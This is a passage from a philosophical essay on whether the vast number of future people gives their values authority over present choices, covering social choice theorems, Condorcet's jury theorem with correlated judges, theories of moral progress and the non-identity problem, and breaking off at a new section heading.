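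In a 1996 paper, Graciela Chichilnisky explains what is wrong with that solution. She represents each possible future as an endless list of utilities, one per generation, on a common scale from 0 to 1. Her criterion must be able to compare any two lists, and must rank a future higher whenever one generation does better and none does worse. She adds two axioms. One forbids a dictatorship of the present, in which every comparison depends only on some finite number of early generations. The other forbids a dictatorship of the future, in which changing the utilities of any finite number of generations never changes a ranking.

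In one possible future, people use up the planet, so the first 100 generations have a utility of 1 and everyone afterwards has 0. In another, every generation has 0.9. If each generation's weight is a tenth smaller than the last, and the weights are scaled to add up to 1, the first future scores 0.99997 and the second scores 0.9. With utility between 0 and 1, everyone born after the hundredth generation together contributes at most 0.00003, so they cannot reverse a larger lead. If the lead were smaller, the same would be true from some later generation onwards. This is why a discounted sum is a dictatorship of the present, whatever the discount rate.

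A long-run average fails in the opposite way, because the first 40,000 generations could live in misery without lowering it. Chichilnisky finds that other familiar criteria also fail. Ramsey's method, which ranks futures by how far they fall short of a blissful level of utility, leaves many pairs unranked because the shortfalls are infinite. Judging a future by its worst-off generation ignores gains to everyone else.

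Her solution adds a discounted sum to a term that depends only on what happens in the very long run. In the example, that term is 0 for the future that uses up the planet and 0.9 for the lasting one. With a weight of 1 on the long run, the totals are about 1 and 1.8, so the lasting future ranks higher. She proves that, given two technical conditions, every criterion that satisfies her axioms has this form.

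The axioms require only that the long run get some weight. With a weight of a tenth instead of 1, the totals would be about 1 and 0.99, and using up the planet would score slightly higher. Chichilnisky therefore rules out ignoring either side but does not say which should prevail when they conflict. Her long-run term is also unaffected by any finite number of generations, so if humanity lasts for 40,000 generations, the term depends entirely on people who will never live.

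In *What Is Sustainable Development?* (1997), Chichilnisky accepts that life on Earth will end and models a renewable resource, such as a forest, over a finite number of generations. As that number grows, the best plan that treats those generations equally spends more and more of its time near the path her criterion favours. At least in her model, the criterion is therefore a reasonable approximation of equal treatment over a long but finite future. But she leaves out population growth, and her utilities measure what each generation gets from its own consumption and environment, not its opinion of how other generations live.

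Ferejohn and Page (1978), in *On the foundations of intertemporal choice*, reached a starker result using less information. They used the framework of Arrow's impossibility theorem, which includes how each person ranks the options but not how strongly she prefers one to another. Arrow wanted a rule that works for any set of rankings, follows unanimous preferences, compares two options only by how people rank those two, and always produces a consistent overall ranking. He proved that with finitely many people and at least three options, any such rule makes someone a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. With infinitely many people, other rules can exist, though Bossert and Suzumura (2010), in *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice*, explain that nobody can define them explicitly.

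Ferejohn and Page added a condition called stationarity. If two histories are identical in the first period, deleting that period and moving everything else up by one should not change how the two are ranked. They showed that under any rule that satisfies both this condition and Arrow's, the first generation is the dictator.

To see why no later generation could have that role, suppose that everyone wants a free river in her own period and cares about nothing else. Let F stand for a free river and P for a piped one, and compare these histories:

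- F, F, P, F, P, …
- F, P, F, P, F, …

Suppose the second generation decides between the histories F, F, P, F, P, … and F, P, F, P, F, …. It chooses the one that begins F, F, because that gives it a free river. If we delete the first period, which the two histories share, they become F, P, F, P, … and P, F, P, F, …. The generation that is now second prefers the history that begins P, F, and this reversal violates stationarity. The problem doesn't arise if the first generation decides, because it is indifferent between histories that differ only after its own period.

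This does not justify favouring the present. Ferejohn and Page concluded that discounting fails a test of fairness, yet discounting at a constant rate satisfies stationarity, because deleting a shared first period leaves the relative weights of the other periods unchanged. Stationarity also favours the first generation, because it lets us delete periods only from the beginning. And the framework leaves out how strongly people care, so the first generation's mild preference for a policy would prevail even if that policy ruined everyone after it.

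Ferejohn and Page did not show that any rule meets all their conditions, and Bossert and Suzumura report that Edward Packel proved in 1980 that none does. Even letting the first generation decide everything fails, because that generation may care about later periods in ways that change when the periods move up by one. Bossert and Suzumura therefore assume that each generation cares only about its own period, and they revise stationarity so that deleting the first period also deletes the first generation's preferences. If they also require society to be indifferent whenever everyone is, exactly one rule satisfies the conditions. Under that rule, the first generation decides, the second decides if the first is indifferent, and so on in order of birth.

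They also describe a stranger rule, which satisfies the original version of stationarity when everyone is selfish. Society finds the earliest period in which the first generation's tastes would favor one history over the other, and ranks the histories by those tastes, even if that period is thousands of years away. So if nobody in any period cared whether a river was piped in 2300, piping it could still count as worse because people in our period would have disliked a pipe in their own time. This violates the requirement, which Harsanyi also imposed, that society be indifferent when everyone is.

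Assuming selfish preferences makes the mathematics work, but it removes the disagreement that matters here. If people care only about their own period, the living have no view of how the future should go, and later people have no such view for us to defer to.

### Counting later preferences when we discount

Some economists have asked how a government should discount if it takes later preferences into account. Caplin and Leahy treat a single person as a series of selves, one for each period. They argue that people discount the past as well as the future, since most of us would rather have done an unpleasant task last week than do it tonight. Each self therefore cares most about its own time, and the selves disagree. The selves would agree only if the person valued past pleasures more than present ones, so that at thirty she cared more about an apple she ate at three than about one she could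 eat today.

Suppose today's self gives tomorrow's enjoyment nine-tenths as much weight as today's, and tomorrow's self gives today's enjoyment no weight because it will be over. Standard practice is to maximise the preferences of today's self, which Caplin and Leahy call the dictatorship of the present. If a planner instead gives the two selves equal weight, today's enjoyment gets a weight of 0.5 and tomorrow's gets 0.95, with 0.45 coming from today's self and 0.5 from tomorrow's. The planner now favours the later period, even though she weights the two selves equally. To treat the two days' enjoyment equally, she would have to give tomorrow's self only a tenth as much weight as today's self.

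The analogy between generations and the stages of a single life is imperfect because later generations are different people, who seem to have a stronger claim to separate consideration. But in the calculation, later people could gain twice, once because we care about them and again because they care about themselves.

Our concern for later generations may not protect them if we do not count them separately. In *Inequality and Social Discounting*, Farhi and Werning (2007) model families in which parents care about their descendants. When a planner considers only the first generation's welfare, the efficient policy lets inequality grow without limit while everyone's consumption falls towards zero. They contrast this with policies that give later generations some weight of their own.

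Living people also disagree about how much the future matters, and adding up their preferences makes the group more impatient about the near future than the distant future. Suppose one person halves the weight she gives to each successive generation and another reduces it by a tenth. Their combined weights for the first three generations are 2, 1.4 and 1.06, a drop of 30% and then one of 24%. The drop gets closer to 10% as the impatient person's weights shrink. A group with these preferences may make plans that it abandons when the time comes. Jackson and Yariv prove that utilitarian aggregation leads to this kind of present bias. In their laboratory experiments, three-quarters of the subjects who chose on behalf of others showed it too.

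Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, show that a planner can avoid the inconsistency. She can discount at a constant rate, agree with every preference that all individuals in all generations share, and give everyone some weight. But if the time horizon is long enough, she generally has to be more patient than the most patient individual. This supports giving later people more weight than most governments do, but it does not follow that she should judge rivers, or anything else, as later people would.

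### Counting people without adopting their values

When we add up everyone's welfare, later people's values enter the sum directly only if welfare consists in getting what one prefers. A hedonist adds up pleasure and subtracts pain, and she would do so even if all hundred trillion later people were ascetics who thought pleasure worthless. Their pleasures would dominate her sum because there are so many of them, but their opinion of pleasure would not count in it. Their opinions would also not count on theories on which friendship or knowledge improves a life whether or not the person living it agrees.

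Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that we should leave many preferences out when we add them up. He distinguished personal preferences, about the goods and opportunities a person will enjoy herself, from external preferences, about what other people get. Suppose a city must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some residents never swim but want the pool because they admire athletes, and others want it because they think the theatre immoral. If the city counts these preferences, Dworkin argued, the swimmers benefit from other people's preferences as well as their own, and theatre-goers lose out because their neighbours look down on them. He thought this was a kind of double counting that violates each person's right to be treated as an equal.

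Dworkin distinguishes personal preferences, such as the wish of someone in 2300 for clean tap water, from external ones, such as her wish that the world have no wild rivers after her death, or her view that we were wrong to keep ours. A planner who followed him would count only personal preferences. Later people would then have an overwhelming say over matters such as their water supply, but neither they nor we would have any say over whether a world without wild rivers is worse.

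H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that this is not double counting, since each person's preference still counts only once. A preference utilitarian can go further and argue that Dworkin's rule is the one that treats people unequally. A conservationist who lives frugally to save a river may care more about the river than about her own comfort. Dworkin's rule would exclude her strongest preference but count her neighbour's wish for a hot tub.

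This seems a fair objection, but counting every preference also has odd results. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a fatal disease and strongly wanting him to be cured. If the stranger recovers years later and Parfit never hears of it, it is hard to believe that the recovery has made Parfit's life better. Later people's wishes about our century are similar, except that they will know how things turned out.

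Weak preferences can also win if enough people have them. If each later person cared about our rivers only a ten-thousandth as much as each of us does, their preferences would still outweigh ours by ten to eight. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen discusses a case of T. M. Scanlon's that tests whether we should accept such results. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful shocks. To free him, we would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think we should free him no matter how many people are watching.

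Mogensen argues that the larger sum may still be the better outcome. Sparing many people a pain slightly milder than Jones's is better than sparing Jones. Sparing far more people a slightly milder pain than that is better again, and further steps of this kind lead to the annoyed viewers. If each step leads to a better outcome, so does the whole series. But he denies that what we ought to do must follow the same steps, so we may still be obliged to free Jones. His argument limits what we may do to the living for the sake of a larger total, but it does not show that the total is the wrong measure of how well things went, which is the question here.

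Preference utilitarians often exclude some preferences. Harsanyi wanted to leave out antisocial ones such as sadism, envy and malice. If a hundred trillion later people enjoyed public cruelty as much as Roman crowds did, he would not have counted their enjoyment in its favour. This is sensible, but someone has to decide which preferences are antisocial, and Harsanyi would not have left that decision to the people who hold them, however many there were.

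If we exclude no preferences, though, we could have good reason to give later people the piped rivers they want without thinking that pipes are better, much as someone may buy her uncle cigars without approving of smoking. The preference utilitarian's standard is that it is good for people to get what they want. If most later people rejected that standard and thought, like Chesterton, that the wishes of ancestors deserve special respect, she would keep her method and count their opposition as one more set of preferences. If she deferred to their values instead, she would have to give up the equal weights that made their number decisive.

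Adding up values as though they were wants also misrepresents what people care about. Suppose a pill could make the conservationist stop minding about rivers. Her preference would no longer be frustrated, but she would refuse the pill because she wants the river saved. People in 2300 who disagree with her will presumably think of their own views in the same way and believe she was mistaken about rivers. We cannot find out whether they are right by adding up preferences.

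## Are later judges more likely to be right because there are more of them?

People in 2300 who see no value in wild rivers will presumably think they are right, however many of them there are. If there is a right answer, their agreement may be evidence of it, just as ten witnesses who describe the same getaway car are more convincing than one.

### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote, and it has three conditions:

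- One answer is correct, whatever the group decides.
- Each member has the same chance of choosing it, and that chance is better than even.
- The members judge independently, so one member's being right does not change the chance that another is right.

If these conditions hold, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer (comparing only groups with an odd number of members, to avoid ties), and its chance of doing so approaches certainty as it grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the judgements to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The majority of a few tosses can easily be wrong, but the majority of a very large number hardly ever is.

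Suppose each member is right 51% of the time. In a group of 1,001, the average number of correct votes is 1,001 × 0.51, or about 510.5, which is 10 votes above the halfway mark. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from that average, is √(1,001 × 0.51 × 0.49), or about 15.8. The average is therefore 0.63 standard deviations above halfway. If we approximate the results with a bell curve, the majority is right about 74% of the time. In a group of 10,001, the average is 100 votes above halfway and the standard deviation is 50, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

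The lead grows in proportion to the size of the group, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that size. If all 8.2 billion living people voted, the lead would average 82 million votes, with a standard deviation of about 45,000, so our majority would already be practically certain to be right. A hundred trillion more judges could hardly improve on that. If our generation and a later one both met Condorcet's conditions, their majorities would almost never disagree. A real conflict between them is therefore a sign that the conditions fail for at least one of them, and comparing their sizes does not help us work out which.

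By the same arithmetic, adding people makes the majority less likely to be right when each person does slightly worse than chance. If each member is right 49% of the time, the majority is right about 26% of the time in a group of 1,001 and 2% of the time in a group of 10,001. If the average Roman was more likely than not to be wrong about slavery, asking more Romans would have made a wrong verdict more likely. David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, rejects Condorcet's assumption that voters are more likely than not to be right.

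A weaker condition is enough when there are more than two possible answers. Christian List and Robert Goodin showed in 2001 that the most popular answer in a very large group is almost certain to be right if each member is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. With five answers, members could choose the right one 24% of the time and each of the others 19% of the time.

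But some truths are hard to recognise because they are specific. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a panel deciding whether the global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees. Its members may well say no even if it will, because the evidence fits nearby figures too. The truth about which rivers to keep wild, and at what cost, could be just as specific.

### Judges who share their mistakes

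Judgements can fail to be independent even if nobody influences anybody else. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, imagine jurors who see more good in a defendant when the weather is sunny. If one juror thinks he is innocent, the sun is more likely to be shining, so the next juror is more likely to think he is innocent too. Shared evidence, language and ways of reasoning have the same effect.

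Let *r* be the correlation between any two judges, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Correlation makes the share of correct votes vary more from one question to the next. If every pair of judges has the same correlation, *n* judges carry only as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. This number gets closer to 1/*r* as *n* grows but never exceeds it. If *r* is 0.01, no group can count as more than 100 independent judges. The table shows what this does to judges who are each right 51% of the time, using the bell curve again.

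| Number of judges | Majority right if independent | Independent judges they count as if *r* = 0.01 | Majority right if *r* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 58% | 50 | 56% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 91 | 58% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 99 | 58% |
| 8.2 billion | almost 100% | 100 | 58% |
| 100 trillion | almost 100% | 100 | 58% |

At a correlation of 0.01, learning that one judge was right would raise the chance that another was right from 51% to only about 51.5%. The moral judgments of people who grew up with the same schools, stories and religion are probably much more correlated than that. At a correlation of 0.1, any number of judges would count as at most ten independent ones, and their majority would be right about 52.5% of the time, compared with 51% for a single judge. It is hard to see how anyone could measure the correlation for moral questions, since we would need to know the right answers first.

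The exact percentages depend on the bell curve, but Dietrich and Spiekermann have proved a similar result without it. They assume that circumstances sometimes help people find the truth and sometimes mislead them, and that help of any given strength is at least as common as misleading of the same strength. Larger groups then do better, but only up to a limit. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time in nine cases out of ten, and 40% of the time in the tenth, where the evidence is misleading. Each judge is right 58% of the time overall. The majority of a huge group would be right about 90% of the time, and adding more judges could not raise that further, because the majority would almost always be wrong in the tenth case.

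We might try to restore independence by looking at one set of circumstances at a time. Once we know the weather, one juror's opinion gives us no further clue about the weather affecting the others. But then the jurors have to do better than chance in every kind of weather, including the kind that misleads them. Dietrich and Spiekermann think realistic groups therefore almost never meet the independence and competence conditions at the same time. Someone born into a slaveholding society faced misleading circumstances on the question of slavery, and so did nearly all of her neighbours.

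Even perfect reasoning can't make up for missing evidence. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List call the classical result that large juries become practically infallible "seemingly unrealistic". If every juror has the same fingerprints and witness reports, a larger jury can interpret this evidence better, but it has no additional evidence.

Later people would be much better evidence if they lived in many separate cultures. If a hundred cultures made unrelated mistakes, they would count as 10,000 independent judges even if people's judgments within each culture had a correlation of 0.01, and a majority of those judges would be right about 98% of the time. But a few thousand people from each culture would do almost as well as billions. Cultures that descend from ours will also inherit some of our mistakes, and all human cultures may share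 errors that come from human nature. A trillion copies of one digital mind, considering the same evidence in the same way, would count as one judge.

### Being later and being more numerous

Later people may be better judges than we are for reasons unrelated to their number. They may have arguments that nobody has thought of yet, and they will know how our choices turned out. Someone in 2300 may know whether towns that buried their rivers in pipes regretted it within a generation or never missed the rivers. These are excellent reasons to listen to her, but they would be just as good if only a thousand people were alive in 2300.

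Small differences in accuracy can matter more than large differences in number. Fifteen independent judges who are each right 70% of the time reach the right answer by majority about 95% of the time. If each judge is right only 51% of the time, it takes about 6,800 of them to do as well. Adding judges can make a group's majority less reliable if the new judges are less accurate than the old ones. Later people could know less than we do, for instance after a collapse that destroyed most records.

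Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, suggests that as few as fifteen people might be enough to decide some moral questions. Chosen at random, they could decide by majority who should draw up a constitution, perhaps after repeating the procedure a few times, and he thinks they may well reach the morally correct decision. He argues that, in decisions about the future, it is more important for the living to aim for morally correct solutions than for anyone to represent possible people. He leaves open how to design a democracy that would reliably find such solutions.

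A large population can still help by producing new evidence. Doctors who run separate tests on the same patient each add information, but a doctor who only rereads the first result does not. Similarly, a larger humanity could try more ways of living, learn from more mistakes, and include more people who could think of a good argument. Size could then make later people wiser, but we would not need to count how many of them held a view, since a handful could tell us what the others had learned.

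Later judges cannot yet tell us what they will conclude. If we could predict which argument will persuade people in 2300, we would already have it and could assess it ourselves. Otherwise, we know only that later judges may have good reasons for some views we now reject, and we don't know which ones. That is a reason to be less sure of ourselves and to avoid irreversible choices, but it gives us no reason to value wild rivers, for example, less rather than more.

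### The record of moral progress

Most people now think that earlier societies were badly wrong about slavery, torture and the rights of women. If views have generally improved over time, we might expect later ones to be better than ours, whatever their content. The philosopher Michael Huemer has argued that many societies have become more liberal over the past few centuries. He thinks the best explanation is that people have come to recognise objective moral truths. Societies that start from different views and reach the same one seem closer to Condorcet's independent judges than people who grew up in one town. But these societies also traded with, conquered and copied one another, so their agreement may have common causes.

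Hanno Sauer accepts that there has been moral progress but denies that moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, can explain it. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), he argues that cultural evolution explains how modern forms of welcome moral change began, and that institutions let societies store and build on their improvements. If he is right, later people might still have better values, but we couldn't infer this from the idea that they had detected more moral truths.

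A more basic worry is that we measure progress by our own values. A commenter on the essay *Future-proof ethics* imagines showing the present to someone from the year 1400, who sees open homosexuality and widely available pornography and concludes that the future is bleak and immoral. If he decided that people should avoid becoming like us, we would find it hard to show him his mistake without appealing to the values he rejects.

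Even random change in values would look like progress to the people living at the end of it. In an online discussion of *Moral progress vs the simple passage of time*, one commenter illustrates this with random walks, in which a society's values take a small step in a random direction each year. The typical distance between two points on such a walk grows with the square root of the time between them, so values from 400 years ago would be about twice as far from ours as those from 100 years ago. To people at any date, past values would therefore seem to move toward their own, and later values would seem to move away.

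The commenter does not think that values change at random, and moral change seems to have had some consistent causes. In the discussion of *Future-proof ethics*, another reader gives three reasons to favour later views. People know more than they used to, and no longer believe in witches. They can look back on how things went, as we can with Nazism. Societies have also extended rights to wider and wider groups, probably not by accident. A third reader replies that the moral circle has also narrowed, since most people have stopped giving weight to ancestors and ghosts. One could answer that we exclude ghosts because we have learned that they do not exist, but this answer relies on better knowledge of the facts, not on a trend towards including more beings.

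Better factual knowledge is the strongest part of this case because people can accept it without already sharing our values. A witch-hunter who learned that there were no witches would have to admit that he had burned innocent people. Other changes are harder to classify. Disapproval of cousin marriage has grown over the past century or so, and another commenter thinks that in the United States this is due to beliefs about genetic risks, which he suspects are exaggerated. Even a change based on science can go too far. A steady trend may also reflect how easily values spread rather than how accurate they are.

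*The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams 2015) gives two arguments that our society is probably guilty of serious wrongdoing without knowing it. The first is that most other societies have been, so ours probably is too. The second is that our practices could be horribly wrong in many ways, and even if each is unlikely, it is quite likely that at least one of them is real. If we had twenty independent suspicions, each with a 5% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one was correct would be about 64%.

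These are good reasons for humility, but they apply to later people as well. If nearly every society has been guilty of some great wrong, the society of 2300 probably will be too. Romans were proud of having given up human sacrifice while still crucifying people, and our descendants could make similar mistakes. Williams's arguments therefore don't show that we should defer to later people, unless we also have reason to think they will have corrected more errors than they introduced.

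Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, tries to keep what is attractive about deferring to later people without assuming that later values are better. In *Future-proof ethics*, he looks for moral decisions that will still seem right after a great deal of moral progress. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, he counts a change as progress only if we have good reason to endorse it, for instance because it results from better knowledge and reasoning. He expects most readers to agree that the growing acceptance of homosexuality was progress in this sense. He does not claim that present values are better overall, or that he should defer to whatever he comes to think, since his views could get worse as well as better.

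Karnofsky also appeals to numbers in *Debating myself*, where his utilitarian side imagines everyone who exists or could ever exist standing in one place. More than 99.999% of them would not be alive yet, and they would be astonished that anyone thought of focusing on the present. But the crowd's size is supposed to show how many people we could benefit. To argue that neglecting them is a moral mistake, the utilitarian side appeals to what a wiser society would think. Karnofsky himself is torn between the two sides and suspects that fully "future-proof" ethics is unattainable.

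A commenter on *Future-proof ethics* imagines people in the far future who grow babies in artificial wombs, raise several until they are three months old, keep the one they like best and painlessly kill the others. The commenter suggests we should seriously consider that our objections may be less well-founded than we think. Perhaps so, but most of us would want to know why these people accept the practice. If they had a convincing argument, one person could give it to us. A hundred trillion people would add very little evidence that the practice was right if they accepted it because it was convenient and everyone around them did.

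### If there are no moral truths

In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe the existence of an objectively correct answer as the main metaphysical assumption behind results like Condorcet's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standard that a society constructed for itself before the vote would be enough to make an answer correct, so the answer need not be a moral truth that exists independently of human beings. If a town has long agreed on principles for the use of common land, there may be a fact about what those principles imply for its river, and a large group may be good at finding it.

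However, the standard cannot depend on the judges' opinions. If piping the river were right in 2300 simply because most people then approved of it, the majority could not be wrong, but its size would not be evidence, because there would be no further fact to discover.

Some people think that each person has her own moral truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theorems in which each voter tries to work out what is correct for her, and the majority tends to find what is correct for most voters. On this view, the majority view in 2300 could be excellent evidence of what is right for most people in 2300, but it would not follow that the same thing is right for us.

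Karnofsky doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares what he would think if he had reflected and learned more, much as someone who thinks taste in art is subjective may still want better taste. Later people's views could be useful to him as a sample of what reflection leads to. How useful depends on whether those people start from concerns like his and reflect in ways he would trust. A friend who shared his concerns and thought about rivers for a year might be a better guide than a trillion people who had never cared about rivers.

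People who think there are no moral truths can still defer to later people about facts. There are right answers to whether a piped river floods less often and whether its fish feel pain, and some of us may value wild rivers because we have those answers wrong. But a heading in Philosophical Multicore's *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026) reads, "Some normative claims evade fact-based analysis." If there are no moral truths, someone who knows all the relevant facts and still wants the river to run free has made no error for later judges to correct.

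## Can numbers confer authority if our choices decide how many will exist?

How many people live in 2300, and which people they are, depends partly on what we do now, but the democratic, aggregative and epistemic arguments all treat the size of the future majority as something we can estimate and not affect. One policy might produce a trillion people who are glad we chose it, and another might produce ten billion different people who are glad we chose that one. It isn't obvious how we could use either group's opinion to choose between the policies.

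### Why different policies produce different people

Each of us grew from one egg and one sperm. If a couple had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child, as distinct from the first as a sibling would be. Anything that changes who meets whom, or when couples conceive, therefore changes who is born. Thomas Schwartz observed in 1979 that large policies do this to whole populations, and Derek Parfit developed the point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a choice between two economic policies, one of which would make people slightly richer over the next century. The choice would affect whom people married and when they had children, and these differences would carry into later generations. Parfit thought it plausible that after three centuries, nobody living in the community under one policy would have been born under the other.

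Our choices also affect which people will exist, and this creates the non-identity problem. Suppose a country picks a cheap way of burying nuclear waste, and in 2300 the waste leaks and makes people ill, though their lives are still worth living. They seem to have a grievance against those who chose this method. But if the country had buried the waste safely, other people would be alive in their place, so the cheap method did not make any of them worse off. Most of us still think the choice was wrong, and the problem is to explain why.

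Tännsjö uses this puzzle to defend the all-affected principle. An opponent might argue that the principle requires us to include everyone our decisions affect, that we affect future people, and that we cannot include them, so the principle demands the impossible. Tännsjö denies that our political decisions affect them. He sorts future people into three groups, relative to a given decision:

- Necessary people will exist whichever way the decision goes.
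- Actual people will in fact exist, as a result of the decision.
- Merely possible people would have existed if the decision had gone another way.

The near future contains many necessary people, meaning those who will exist whatever we decide, but Tännsjö thinks that hardly any are left a few generations after a major political decision. The few who remain probably live in places too isolated for the decision to affect them. The other people who actually exist by then owe their existence to the decision, so it did not make their lives better or worse than they would have been. Merely possible people never exist, so there is nobody to affect. Tännsjö allows that a private act can harm someone many generations later, as when a person hides a can of poisoned food that a stranger eventually finds and eats.

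If Tännsjö is right, the democratic argument would have to exclude nearly all its future voters, because we could affect our close descendants but not a hundred trillion people spread over a million years. He expects our ordinary concern for our families to protect those close descendants.

However, one of his own cases suggests that his sense of "affect" is too narrow. He supposes that we create many people whose lives are so miserable that they are worth not living. These people would be likely to ask why we did this to them. Tännsjö replies that it is hard to see this as affecting them, because refraining would not have improved their situation; they would never have existed. But if we can create people in agony without affecting them, then being affected, in his sense, can't be what gives people a claim on us.

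### Ten billion happy people or eleven billion others

Tännsjö also considers a looser way of speaking, in which bringing people into existence benefits them if their lives are worth living. Suppose policy A would lead to ten billion people with very happy lives, and policy B to eleven billion other people whose lives are barely worth living. Spokespeople for the future sit in the legislature and vote as the people they represent would want. The result of the vote depends on whom they represent and how many votes each of those people gets.

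One option is to give people votes in proportion to what they have at stake. Tännsjö measures the stake by comparing a person's life with never existing. If never existing counts as zero, a very happy life as 100 and a life barely worth living as 1, the votes come out like this:

| Who has votes | For A | For B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people who come to exist | 10 billion, if we choose A | 11 billion, if we choose B | Whatever we choose wins |
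| All possible people, one vote each | 10 billion | 11 billion | B |
| All possible people, by stakes | 1,000 billion | 11 billion | A |
| All possible people, by stakes, if B has 1,100 billion people | 1,000 billion | 1,100 billion | B |

If only the people who come to exist have votes, they approve of whatever we do, which would leave us free to do as we like. Tännsjö thinks that is the wrong answer, and that choosing B because eleven is more than ten is even worse. If votes are weighted by stakes, the happier population wins, but it would still lose to a large enough population with lives barely worth living. Parfit called this result the repugnant conclusion. A rule that gives each possible person votes in proportion to the value of her life always picks the policy with the largest total welfare, so it is equivalent to total utilitarianism.

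Tännsjö is a total utilitarian who accepts the repugnant conclusion, so he does not object in principle. But he expects many people to object, and he thinks the exercise stretches the ideas of affecting and representing people too far. He concludes that democracy, as a way of adding up interests, has reached its limit here, so he wants the living to look for the morally correct decision instead.

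That seems right, because nobody could hand out the weighted votes without first deciding how good each life would be, and anyone who knew that could add up the totals without an election. Tännsjö sets aside rules that would give less weight to lives barely worth living because he thinks they express special moral outlooks, which have no place in a method for aggregating interests. But the view that a person gains by coming into existence is also a moral outlook. The election can't settle whether that view is correct, because its designers have already assumed an answer.

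### Interests that anyone would have

People who heard Tännsjö present his argument often objected that decisions about nuclear waste do not depend on which individuals will exist. They said that whoever lives in 2300 will need clean water, so we can act against their interests without knowing who they are. Tännsjö calls this a fallacy. He argues that anyone in 2300 whose life is worth living must be glad, for her own sake, that we buried the waste badly, because otherwise she would never have lived. He doubts that these people could share an interest in our burying it properly if none of them has that interest individually. He agrees that burying the waste badly is wrong, but thinks we have to explain why without appealing to the interests of the people who fall ill.

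The objection survives if we drop the comparison with never existing. Someone without clean water lacks something she needs, even if she could not have lived in a world where she had it. In 1982 Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who conceive a child only because a rich man has paid them for a slave. The child would not exist without the sale, and his life may be worth living, but it is hard to deny that his parents wronged him. Some philosophers say that we harm people if we cause them to exist below a certain level of well-being, whether or not they could have existed above it. Tännsjö treats this as a revision of ordinary language. Perhaps it is, but that seems a poor defence of what the parents did.

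The same dispute arises over digital minds. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that mistreats Emma, a digital mind modelled on a human brain. The company argues that her life is good on balance and that it would not have created her otherwise. The paper includes an analogy in response from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says he could not justify stealing $1,000 from a colleague by pointing out that he had once supported her pay rise. The analogy is imperfect, because the colleague could have had the pay rise without the theft, while the company claims that Emma could not have had her life without the mistreatment. However, Kavka's couple could also claim that their son could not have had his life without being mistreated.

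So we can probably wrong later people by neglecting their interests, whoever they turn out to be. This does much less to give their values authority. Everyone needs clean water, but whether people in 2300 want wild rivers depends on who is born and how they grow up. Some moral views may be equally predictable. Nearly any population would condemn us for poisoning its water, and if every possible population would hold a view, that view doesn't depend on which population we create. But this would be just as true if all the possible populations were small.

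### A majority cannot justify the choice that made it

Suppose we can choose between a future of ten billion people who love wild rivers and a future of a trillion people who would divert them all into pipes. Whichever group we choose will approve of our choice. The trillion could outvote the ten billion only in an electorate that contained both groups, and no such electorate will ever exist. The trillion will be the majority only if we choose them, so their being the majority cannot be our reason for choosing them. That would be like holding a referendum on whether to admit ten million government supporters as citizens and letting them vote in it.

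A trillion satisfied people would give more total approval than ten billion. But an argument based on this total relies on the principle that more approval is better, rather than on the authority of the majority. The living would be applying that principle whether or not the trillion agreed with it.

The problem is most obvious with decisions that risk human extinction, where later people seemed to have their strongest claim to a say because the effects never fade. If we let humanity die out, there will be no later people to condemn us, and if we prevent it, a hundred trillion people may be grateful. Since no later majority will oppose us in either case, the prospect of being outvoted gives us no reason to prevent extinction. There are other good reasons to prevent it, such as the value of the lives that people would otherwise have led.

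The circle also limits what later majorities can tell us about how well the future goes. If we judge each future by the values most common in it, the trillion will rate their own world best and the ten billion will rate theirs best, so we cannot say which future would go better.

Later people can still decide matters that arise once they exist. Immigrants who had no vote on their own admission can vote in the next election, and people in 2300 can vote on their river. They can also condemn the choice that produced them, just as a woman whose grandparents met in a refugee camp may be glad to be alive and still think the war was a terrible wrong. If most of the trillion came to believe that we should have chosen the ten billion, their testimony would be remarkable because it would go against the choice that gave them life, but a few thousand of them could tell us the same thing.

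### Choices that leave the numbers alone

In the short run, many choices change neither who will exist nor how many people there will be. Some three billion people will be born in the next 25 years, so most of the people who will be alive in 2050 are alive already. But because they are alive already, they are not a future majority, and most of them can speak for themselves now. Only acts with hardly any side effects, such as hiding a can of poisoned food, leave the same people in existence in the distant future.

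Many more choices change who will exist but may leave the number about the same. Ten billion people might live in 2300 whichever way we bury the waste, though they would be different people. For cases like this, Parfit proposed that an outcome is worse if the people who live are worse off than the people who would have lived instead. This explains why the leaky method is wrong even though nobody can say it made her life worse. However, the principle compares only how well off people are, so it gives no weight to their views about rivers.

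If a choice doesn't change how many people will exist, we can't be accused of creating a majority by adding people. Suppose that, whatever we decide, ten billion people will live in 2300 and most of them will want the rivers piped. The earlier arguments for deferring to them are then as strong or as weak as before. But if our decision also changed what children learn about rivers, the majority's view would depend on us even though the number of people did not.

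Few important choices meet both conditions. The argument from numbers is most impressive when there are 12,000 later people for each of us, but it is hard to think of a major decision that would not affect whether those hundred trillion people exist. Decisions about extinction, birth rates, space settlement and digital minds could make the ratio six to one or 12,000 to one because they change how many people there will be.

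### Making voters by copying them

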